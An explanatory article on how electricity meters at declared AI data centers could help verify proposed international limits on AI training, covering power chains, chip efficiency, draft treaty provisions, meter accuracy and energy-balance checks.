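# Electricity metering of declared data centers in proposed international AI agreements

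## What does it mean to meter a declared data center?

Electricity metering of declared data centers is a proposed way to check that states keep an agreement to limit the training of AI models. Each state would report its large AI data centers, open them to monitoring, and allow meters that record how much electricity they use. No such agreement is in force, but drafts exist. One, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists power measurement among its methods for checking how declared sites use their chips.

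Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train AI models beyond a certain size. One of them has declared a data center with a capacity of one gigawatt, enough electricity for around a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). An inspector from the other state stands in the site's substation, where the supply comes in, and reads 700 megawatts off a meter. The operators explain that the chips are answering users' questions with a model that existed before the agreement. The inspector has to work out how far the reading supports that explanation. Below, "the inspected state" means the state that owns the site, and "the inspectorate" means whoever monitors it, whether the rival state or an international body.

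### What the agreement limits

In training, a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. In inference, the trained model answers requests. Both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation of the sort a pocket calculator does. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot answer at around 10^14, so a training run takes about as much computation as a trillion answers. ChatGPT users were already sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Very roughly, a year of answers at that rate takes as much computation as one training run. Large-scale inference therefore also uses a lot of power, and a high meter reading does not by itself show that a site is training.

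A compute cap is an agreed limit on computation, which can apply either to the total operations used to train one model or to a site's capacity in operations per second (FLOP/s). A training pause halts some or all training, and may or may not allow existing models to keep running. Either rule needs a definition of training. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. For three developers, final runs took less than a quarter of research and development spending on computation. A rule that covered only final runs would not limit most of the computation used in development.

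### From the grid connection to the chip

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. If the declared site draws a steady 500 megawatts all day, it uses 12,000 megawatt-hours. It uses the same amount if it draws 1,000 megawatts for twelve hours and nothing for the other twelve. An inspector who reads only the daily energy total would see no difference between the two days, but a minute-by-minute log of power would show it.

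The electricity may come from the grid, from a power plant that serves the site directly, or from both. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues write in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) that sites needing more than 100 megawatts should connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, whereas a traditional data center of a few megawatts can use the local distribution network. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on on-site gas generators and connect to the grid later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for its Memphis, Tennessee, site just across the state border in Mississippi. An inspectorate that metered only the grid connection at sites like these could miss much of the supply.

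Transformers then bring the voltage down. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during training, describes a typical path from a 13.8-kilovolt utility supply through an on-site substation and switchgear into the building. Mohammadi and colleagues give 480 volts as the usual distribution voltage inside the building, where part of the supply goes to chillers, pumps and lights and the rest to the computers.

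The computers' share of the electricity passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. In a traditional data center, the battery carries the load for a few seconds until backup generators take over. These generators usually burn diesel, and the plans for one site serving the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them. Epoch AI points out that at gigawatt scale, their emissions could reach a threshold in US air-pollution law within a few hours of running, which in effect restricts them to emergencies.

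After the UPS, distribution units and branch circuits carry the power to the racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks draws more than 100 because it holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Further converters lower the voltage to about one volt at the processor. This power chain is changing as racks draw more power. Song and colleagues calculate that a one-megawatt rack on the conventional 48-volt supply would need about 20,000 amperes, and they describe a shift to 800 volts of direct current, which requires fewer conversions. Inspectors who wanted to install meters inside a data center with this newer supply would need instruments built for direct current.

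An on-site battery can make the power drawn from the grid differ from the power the computers use. Song and colleagues give the example of a 60-megawatt site that discharges its battery between six and nine in the evening. The load at the grid connection falls even if the computers don't slow down, so an inspector who judged their activity from a power reading at seven o'clock would underestimate it. Because the battery has to recharge, the energy total over a day or more is still nearly right.

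Only part of the inspector's 700 megawatts reaches the computers. That part, called the IT load, excludes cooling, conversion losses and building services. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. Song and colleagues use a breakdown for colocation data centers, which rent space to many customers, in which only 56% of the electricity reaches computers, a PUE of about 1.8. With these three values, 700 megawatts at the substation means an IT load of about 640, 490 or 390 megawatts. PUE also varies with the weather, since cooling takes more power on hot days. An inspectorate that wants to know the IT load has to trust the operator's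 PUE or install a second set of meters on the supply to the computers.

Not all of the IT load goes to AI chips either. Epoch AI estimates that at a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers at peak operation, the servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, because they also contain ordinary processors and other parts. All the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 40% of the site's power. At full load, a one-gigawatt site would use roughly 710 megawatts for IT equipment, including 630 for the servers, of which 410 would go to the GPUs.

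The last link is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak operations that a workload performs. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 400 trillion a second. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a research institute of the electric power industry, reports that xAI trained its Grok 3 model on at least 100,000 H100s, using roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that training would take 100,000 H100s a little under four months.

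Energy policy papers often use "utilisation" to mean how busy the hardware is, rather than the share of its peak operations it performs. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) uses the word this way when it puts typical utilisation at 30–40% in clusters with many clients. A chip can be busy all day and still carry out well under half the operations it could at peak.

### How large the sites are

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images of their cooling equipment, permits and company documents. It expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. (Epoch counts 8-bit operations, but counting 16-bit operations would give the same number for any chip that, like the H100, performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate.) The table shows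 the five largest sites by IT power in Epoch's data for late 2026, with a large Chinese site for comparison. The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
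| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia (DayOne) | 473 | 490,000 | 1,040 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

The largest site by power is only third by computing capacity. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Colossus 2 on newer Nvidia chips. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. A limit in megawatts would therefore allow much more computing for the state with more efficient chips, and an inspector can learn little about a site's computing capacity from a power reading without knowing which chips the site uses.

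These capacity estimates are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 96 sites it covers have 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts in all, but they typically draw 60–80% of what they could because of idle time and maintenance. The inspector's reading of 700 megawatts at a one-gigawatt site would therefore be normal.

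In mid-2024 the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has since doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the power record at ten months. Together these trends imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record-holding site grows by roughly 40% a year. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028.

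### Three questions for the inspectorate

To verify the agreement, the inspectorate has to find out whether the inspected state's declaration is accurate, whether the state uses its declared chips as the agreement permits, and whether it has left anything undeclared. A meter at a declared site can help answer the first two questions, but it provides no information about what the state may have built elsewhere.

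Metering can help check whether a declaration is accurate. A declaration would give a site's location, chips and power supply, and the chips limit how much power the computers can draw. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 processors, whose servers needed about 210 megawatts. Epoch's allowance for network and other equipment brings the IT load to 239 megawatts. If a state declared only this cluster and meters on the computers' side showed 300 megawatts, the declaration would be incomplete. A reading of 180 megawatts would prove much less, because the chips might be partly idle, the state might have installed fewer than it declared, or it might be running undeclared chips while keeping the total below 239 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checks become difficult where a site mixes older, less efficient chips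 with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

Declarations also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the site grew from seven working buildings and 398 megawatts of IT power in June 2025 to eighteen buildings and 1,037 megawatts by October 2026. A meter on the incoming supply would show the added load as each new building started operating, even if the declaration had not been updated.

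It is harder to tell from a meter what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let states keep running existing AI services under supervision, so a declared site could lawfully run at full power all year. A single site can also do several jobs. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and EPRI notes that OpenAI and Google have in recent years reported giving similar amounts of power to training and to inference. A meter can show how active a site is and how that activity changes over time. If the agreement required the site to be idle, a reading of 700 megawatts would be strong evidence of a violation. If the agreement permitted inference, the same reading would be consistent with both the operators' explanation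 and a forbidden training run.

The inspectorate needs other tools for undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections of suspect locations, satellite and infrared images, information from equipment suppliers, whistleblower programmes, and tracking of chips from owner to owner. It adds that hidden sites are harder to find when training is spread across many small clusters, though whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work. A secret room inside a declared building is a borderline case. If the room draws on the metered supply, the meter records its load and the inspectorate may notice a discrepancy. If it has a separate feed, someone has to find the room itself, and the same paper suggests checking building designs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

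A state could keep electricity use at every declared data center within the agreed limits and train its model at an undeclared one. Epoch AI searches for large AI sites using satellite images, permits and news reports, and in December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. Much of the gap comes from Epoch AI's choice to focus on large, recent sites, most of them American, rather than from concealment. But it says that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

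## Which proposals call for power measurement, and what do they require?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty that allows power measurement at declared sites but does not require it. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published it in November 2025 with a commentary on each article. Inspectors need an agreement to give them access to a rival state's substations and to set a limit they can check their readings against, and this treaty would do both. Three other research reports discuss power measurement as a technique that an agreement could use, but do not draft a treaty.

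### Limits and declarations in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the authors define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft regulates training through three thresholds. The table shows how quickly a small cluster and a large data center could reach each one. The authors assume that the chips perform 8-bit operations at half their peak rate. The times for 10^23 FLOP are scaled from the authors' figures for the other two thresholds.

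| Threshold | Rule for training above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 100 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

The 10^23 limit is mainly for models that predate the agreement. Developers have already released the weights of many of these models, so states can't stop people from using them, but states can forbid large modifications.

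The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a hundredth of the computation used to train a recent leading model. It is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The proposal sets the ceiling low because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, by about a factor of three each year according to an estimate it cites. The coalition could change all three thresholds later.

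A state would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it began and submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Because the inspectors would have reviewed the code, they would know what the chips were doing during a permitted run, and a power reading could only be a further check.

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so experiments count as well as final runs. Each threshold applies to a single run, but a meter measures the electricity used by the whole site. Even a perfect conversion from electricity to FLOP would give one total for all the training and inference there. The inspectorate could not compare that total with a limit on one run unless it also knew how much chip time each run had used.

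Article V would require states to place every cluster of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as one ordinary server rack, so the declared facilities could range from a single room to the gigawatt site at New Carlisle. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to consolidate further.

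Each state would have 120 days to locate its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Article V would not require a state to provide information about a site's electricity supply, such as its grid connections, on-site generators or batteries, all of which affect what a meter at the substation shows. Inspectors could estimate the load from the chips in the register, but they would have to find the incoming supplies themselves or obtain the information under some other rule. The draft leaves many technical details to annexes that nobody has written yet.

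Under Article V, states would aim to keep other computers, apart from supporting equipment, out of the declared facilities. Less of the measured power would then go to work unrelated to AI, which would make the readings easier to interpret. According to the proposal, this separation is not strictly necessary, and its inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

### What Article VII provides

The provision on power is in Article VII, under which states would accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at their declared sites. It lists six kinds of method:

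- inspectors at the site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network activity
- mechanisms on the chips themselves, including ones that could disable them remotely
- declarations by the operator of what the chips are running
- re-running of declared work to confirm that the declarations are accurate

The methods "may include" these six, and the technical body would choose among them and update its choice. A coalition could therefore comply with the article without installing any meters.

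The proposal does not rely on power measurement alone because, according to the commentary, monitoring from a data center's perimeter can provide "some clues" from power draw, heat and network bandwidth, but reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of the listed methods, such as cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips. The commentary compares perimeter monitoring to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but could not go inside. Meters on individual halls or racks would show more than measurement from outside the building, but Article VII does not specify where in the power chain a meter should go.

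Article VII also covers cases in which verification fails. If the technical body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance about some chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism would continually confirm that they stayed off. A meter would be an obvious way to do this, though the draft does not mention one. The rule also gives the inspected state a reason to accept intrusive monitoring, since it could lose the use of a data center that it did not let the coalition check. The rule could apply often in the early years because, according to the paper, until remote monitoring technology matures, chips will probably need to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

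The technical body could treat sites differently according to their sensitivity. A military or intelligence data center might have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Meters would probably matter most at such sites, because meters reveal less than an inspector with access to the code would. But the inspectorate would also have the least other evidence there for interpreting the readings.

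Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it collects, including monitoring data, unfiltered to the verification programmes of the United States and China. If the body logged the power draw of a data center in Texas, China would receive the log. The draft does not give other coalition members the same right.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a version of the text with a different inspection body. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. Most council decisions would need a simple majority. In the MIRI draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. Either country could therefore block a new metering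 rule under the MIRI draft, but could be outvoted on the agency's council.

The MIRI draft also discusses electricity in an appendix on finding undeclared chips. The appendix rates power monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and gives it no rating for smaller ones. The chips in a 10,000-H100 cluster draw about seven megawatts. The appendix also notes that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share them more easily. That would also be a reason to meter declared sites, provided the readings were not detailed enough to reveal what the chips were doing.

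Article VIII would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data center with efficient chips uses less electricity for the same computation and is easier to hide. As a side effect, the restriction would keep the amount of computation per megawatt roughly constant at declared sites. Without it, each new generation of chips would allow more computation under the same power limit.

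### Earlier reports on measuring power

Two of the MIRI draft's authors had already written about power measurement in 2024. One of them, Peter Barnett, co-wrote *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centers. The paper doesn't propose particular limits, but gives examples of what an agreement might contain, such as a FLOP threshold, a licence for each training run or a maximum size for data centers.

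The paper classifies energy monitoring as a "national technical means", the arms control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. The monitoring could be passive, using grid data obtained through espionage, or active, using devices that measure activity on the grid. The paper's short account does not explain how a state would place such devices on a rival's grid without the rival's consent. As a precedent, it cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected the growth figures were exaggerated.

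Wasil and colleagues expect that accurate measurements of the energy reaching a data center could be used to estimate reasonably well how many FLOP it performed, and so whether it was larger than the agreement allowed. They warn that such coarse measurements might detect only large violations. The difference in computing per megawatt between Abilene and Horinger supports this warning, because an analyst who knew only a foreign site's power draw could misjudge its computing by at least that much. Inspectors at a declared site could avoid much of this error because they would have the chip register. Wasil and colleagues also mention that the method could be evaded by masking a data center's energy use or building the data center inside a power plant.

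Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, earlier wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart. The report describes how states could verify three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. The limit on training is "some agreed-upon threshold", and the report does not give a number. States would report the data centers that house their AI chips, count the chips and keep a register.

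Scher and Thiergart include power draw among the measurements that sensors could take from outside a chip, along with data traffic within and between servers. They doubt that such measurements alone could show whether a chip was training a model. They assume a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the agreement, and such a state could accept a 20% slowdown in training to disguise it as inference. They argue that power readings would be more useful if inspectors could first look at the code and record a baseline while the chips did approved work.

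They have more confidence in limiting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the site. That would be enough to answer text requests but not to take part in a large training run. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body impose limits of this kind. The limits prevent the forbidden activity, whereas a meter can only help detect it afterwards.

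The most detailed account of power measurement is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND. The paper doesn't propose a limit of its own, but its methods could check many rules, including compulsory safety tests and a halt to the development of a dangerous model, if the activity uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

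A run of that scale, with 5,000 H100s running for three months, would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed MIRI assumes, roughly forty times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A state could therefore break the MIRI rules with a run too small for these methods to detect reliably.

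Organisations with large amounts of computing capacity would declare their chips and what they used them for. The declarations would include model weights, code, training data and records of use, which the inspectorate would examine using technology designed to keep the contents confidential. They would cover much more than the MIRI register of chips, though the MIRI draft also lets the technical body ask operators what their chips are running.

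The report describes six "layers" of verification, each intended to give largely independent evidence of compliance. They are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensor layer does not consist of meters alone. Trusted computers would re-run samples of the declared work to confirm that it happened as described, and the sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for nearly all the chips' activity. Baker and colleagues outline three ways to make that comparison:

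- The inspectorate counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with the time the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently.
- It estimates the number of operations from the electricity used and compares it with the number declared.
- It compares the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

All three need a declaration to compare with the readings. The authors write that there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation even from such measurements, because utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, hardware and software.

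A few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data center, but the inspectorate would then have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. To count chip-hours, Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server, and they allow for coarser or finer measurement. Metering individual chips would be most precise, but it might require changing the servers' design and installing millions of devices. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the owner's staff watched, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisation would employ the inspectors.

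The paper predicts that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on several unfinished tasks. These include designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and developing better models of how much power a given workload should draw.

Whether an agreement needs power readings depends on what it limits. Baker and colleagues point out that if a compute cap restricts only how much computing capacity a state owns, inspectors have to check that the state has declared all its large clusters, but not what those clusters are doing. For such a cap, inspectors could rely mainly on chip counts, and metering would be an optional check on the declaration. The MIRI draft limits the size of training runs, so it requires evidence of how clusters are used.

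These reports agree that power readings are supplementary evidence, but their agreement is weaker support than it may seem because the reports are not independent. They share some authors, Scher and Thiergart cite Baker and colleagues' then-unpublished work, and the MIRI draft cites both reports. Their reasons are technical, however, and anyone with a meter and a cluster of chips could test them.

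### The political position in late 2026

The political initiatives of late 2026 are much less specific than the research proposals. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. It lists neither power monitoring nor a limit on computation. Negotiators could later include meters under "independent checks", but without a limit on training or computing capacity, there would be nothing to verify with them.

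In the United States, AI companies and their staff have taken the initiative. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort could fund the unfinished work on sensors and enclosures.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation's main elements are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported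 in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Electricity is not one of these elements, and a meter would add little under a domestic law of this kind. Evaluators inside a company can examine the work directly, so they have less need to infer it from power use. Power readings also might not reveal a breach of the proposed wait, which restricts what a model may be used for, because the chips could draw just as much power during permitted work. Power measurement is more valuable when two rival states want to check each other and neither will show the other its code.

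The MIRI draft presents the full agreement as a distant goal. It describes one hypothetical path towards it, which starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China and early research on verification. The two states then exchange confidential information, including the locations and capacities of their data centers. They establish and test methods of verifying how chips are used only in the third stage, which is when meters would be used. The American–Chinese commitment that the draft cites as a starting point dates from 2024 and concerns AI control of nuclear weapons, not data centers. Even if states adopt the Manchester Compact in 2027, the subjects it covers would belong to the early part of that path.

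### Who would install and read the meters

The four research proposals leave many practical details open, including how often to take readings. Under MIRI's assumptions, about a tenth of the chips at Colossus 2 could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and a daily energy total would not show when the run took place. Article VII requires continuous verification but does not specify an interval for power readings or how large a discrepancy should lead to an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest readings frequent or random enough that an operator could not reduce the load before each one.

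The table compares the arrangements for the meters themselves.

| Proposal | Who installs the meter | Who reads it | Level of measurement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Not specified | Member states, coordinated by the technical body; all data go to the United States and China | Not specified | Help confirm that declared chips are not doing forbidden training |
| Wasil and colleagues | The monitoring state, without consent; no meter needed if it obtains grid data by espionage | The monitoring state | Electricity reaching the whole site | Detect unauthorised data centers and training runs |
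| Scher and Thiergart | Not specified | An inspector; employer not specified | AI chips, using external sensors | Compare power draw with a baseline from approved work |
| Baker and colleagues | Not specified; both sides vet the design | Inspectors on site, with the owner's staff present; employer not specified | Suggested at each server's power distribution unit; coarser or finer levels possible | Check that declared work accounts for nearly all chip use |

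## How would the meters be installed, checked and trusted by both sides?

None of the four research proposals describes the meter, but utilities already use suitable ones to bill large customers. An inspectorate could install the same kind at a declared data center. Getting two rival states to trust the same reading would be harder.

### How a large meter works

At a substation that supplies one gigawatt at 230 kilovolts, each of the three live conductors carries about 2,500 amperes, far too much for an electronic meter. A voltage transformer and a current transformer on each conductor therefore produce scaled-down copies of the voltage and current. If the voltage transformers divide by 2,000 and the current transformers by 600, the meter receives about 66 volts and 4.2 amperes from each conductor.

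The meter samples the voltage and current signals thousands of times a second. For each conductor, it multiplies the voltage by the current at the same instant, and the average of these products is the conductor's power. The power in the three conductors adds up to about 833 watts, and multiplying by the two transformer ratios gives one gigawatt again. To measure energy, the meter adds up the power over time. A steady gigawatt for fifteen minutes is 250 megawatt-hours.

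The meter has to multiply voltage by current at each instant because the two can rise and fall slightly out of step. When they do, power flows back towards the grid for part of each cycle, and the site uses less power than separate measurements of voltage and current would suggest. Engineers call the ratio of actual power to the power suggested by those separate measurements the power factor, which is 1 when voltage and current are exactly in step.

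### What 0.2% means at one gigawatt

Billing meters come in accuracy classes. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, has classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S for meters that work through transformers (IEC 2020). The United States has classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. ANSI, the national standards institute, used to publish these as a separate standard, but they have been part of the general metering code since 2022. ANSI lists C12.1-2026 as the current edition of that code.

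A class 0.2S meter may be wrong by up to 0.2% at a power factor of 1, and by more at lower power factors, according to powerquality.blog's *Revenue Accurate vs. Revenue Certified/Grade* (2026). At one gigawatt, 0.2% is 2 megawatts, enough to run more than a thousand H100s with their overheads. The voltage and current transformers outside the meter add their own errors. If each can also be wrong by 0.2%, the total error could reach 6 megawatts in the worst case. If the three errors are independent, about 3.5 megawatts is more realistic because they partly cancel.

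Random errors matter less than constant ones because they mostly cancel out when readings are averaged. If each one-minute reading is typically 2 megawatts too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the average of a day's 1,440 readings will typically be off by about 50 kilowatts (2 megawatts divided by the square root of 1,440). For this reason, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) leave random noise out of their analysis in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which finds that even a perfect meter limits hidden computation only weakly.

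A meter that always reads 0.2% low misses 48 megawatt-hours a day at a one-gigawatt site, and longer monitoring does not reduce this error. Technicians can remove the bias by calibrating the meter, which involves connecting a more accurate reference meter to the same supply and correcting for the difference. They have to repeat the test because components age. In Britain, a code from Elexon (2012), the company that administers settlement in the wholesale electricity market, specifies how often operators must calibrate billing meters and test them on site.

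Tampering can also produce a constant bias. Connecting a resistor across the terminals of a current transformer diverts part of its output past the meter, which lowers every reading by the same proportion. Changing the current ratio in the meter's settings from 600 to 500 makes the meter record a gigawatt as 833 megawatts. Averaging would not reveal either change, but a new calibration would if it covered the transformers and settings as well as the meter.

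A small bias does little harm if the inspectorate only wants to detect changes. A meter that reads 0.2% low will show a new 20-megawatt load as a rise of 19.96 megawatts.

A meter's accuracy class does not determine how often it records readings, and billing systems commonly keep only a total for each quarter or half hour. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate a way to recognise AI training from power readings. Their method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing meters already sample much faster than this internally, but the inspectorate would need a meter that also stores readings at the rate the method requires.

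### Where the meters would sit

The table compares four positions at a one-gigawatt site. The number of racks is based on the assumption that each draws about 137 kilowatts, as in the first cluster at Colossus 2.

| Position | Number of meters | What they add | Costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few, one per incoming circuit | The total supply from the grid | Cheap, but they miss on-site generation and include cooling |
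| Generators and batteries | One per generator or group; one two-way meter per battery | The rest of the supply, and the effect of the battery | Inspectors must find every generator, including backup units |
| Hall feeders | Tens | The split between computers and cooling, and the location of a discrepancy | Installation may require switching off a feeder |
| Racks | About 4,600 | The load of each rack | Thousands of devices to check, close to sensitive equipment |

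Meters at the grid connection are cheap partly because the utility has usually installed the transformers already. A wiring diagram from the British supplier npower Business Solutions shows a test terminal block between the transformers and the meter. An inspectorate could connect its own meter at such a block without interrupting the supply. The inspectorate would still have to test the transformers, because they belong to a company in the inspected state.

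Sub-metering makes small discrepancies easier to find. At the grid connection, an error of 2 megawatts could hide about fifteen racks. On a feeder supplying a 50-megawatt hall, an error of 0.2% is 100 kilowatts, which is less than one rack uses.

Thousands of rack meters would not necessarily give a more accurate total than a few large meters. If each rack meter had an independent bias of about 0.5%, the biases would largely cancel and the total would be off by only about 50 kilowatts. But if a shared design flaw made every meter read 0.5% low, the total would be off by about 3 megawatts. Ordinary current transformers also would not work on racks supplied with direct current.

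The budget may determine how far down the power chain the meters go. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The MIRI draft's threshold is 16 H100s, a cluster that costs $500,000. At 1%, that leaves $5,000 for all the monitoring equipment, including the power meters.

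### Checking the meters against each other

Energy that enters a site has to go somewhere, so meters at different points can check one another. Over any period:

grid supply + on-site generation − export − increase in storage = sum of the sub-meters + losses

The losses are energy that turns into heat in the transformers and cables between the supply meters and the sub-meters. Engineers can estimate them from the equipment's test records. Here is an invented example for one day at a site with its own gas turbines and a battery.

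| Item | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Grid supply | 15,700 |
| On-site generation | +1,440 |
| Export to the grid | −240 |
| Increase in battery charge | −100 |
| **Supplied to the site** | **16,800** |
| Computer halls | 12,000 |
| Cooling | 3,840 |
| Building services | 240 |
| Estimated losses | 240 |
| **Accounted for** | **16,320** |
| **Gap** | **480** |

The site used an average of 700 megawatts, but 20 of them are missing from the sub-meter readings, which comes to 480 megawatt-hours over the day. Assume that every meter, with its transformers, is accurate to within 0.5%, and that the estimate of losses is accurate to within 50 megawatt-hours. Even if all the errors pointed in the same direction, they would explain only about 220 of the missing megawatt-hours.

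The missing energy could be going to an undeclared room through a cable that branches off before the sub-meters. Twenty megawatts would supply roughly ten thousand H100s and their overheads. But a faulty current transformer on one hall feeder or a poor estimate of the losses could cause the same gap.

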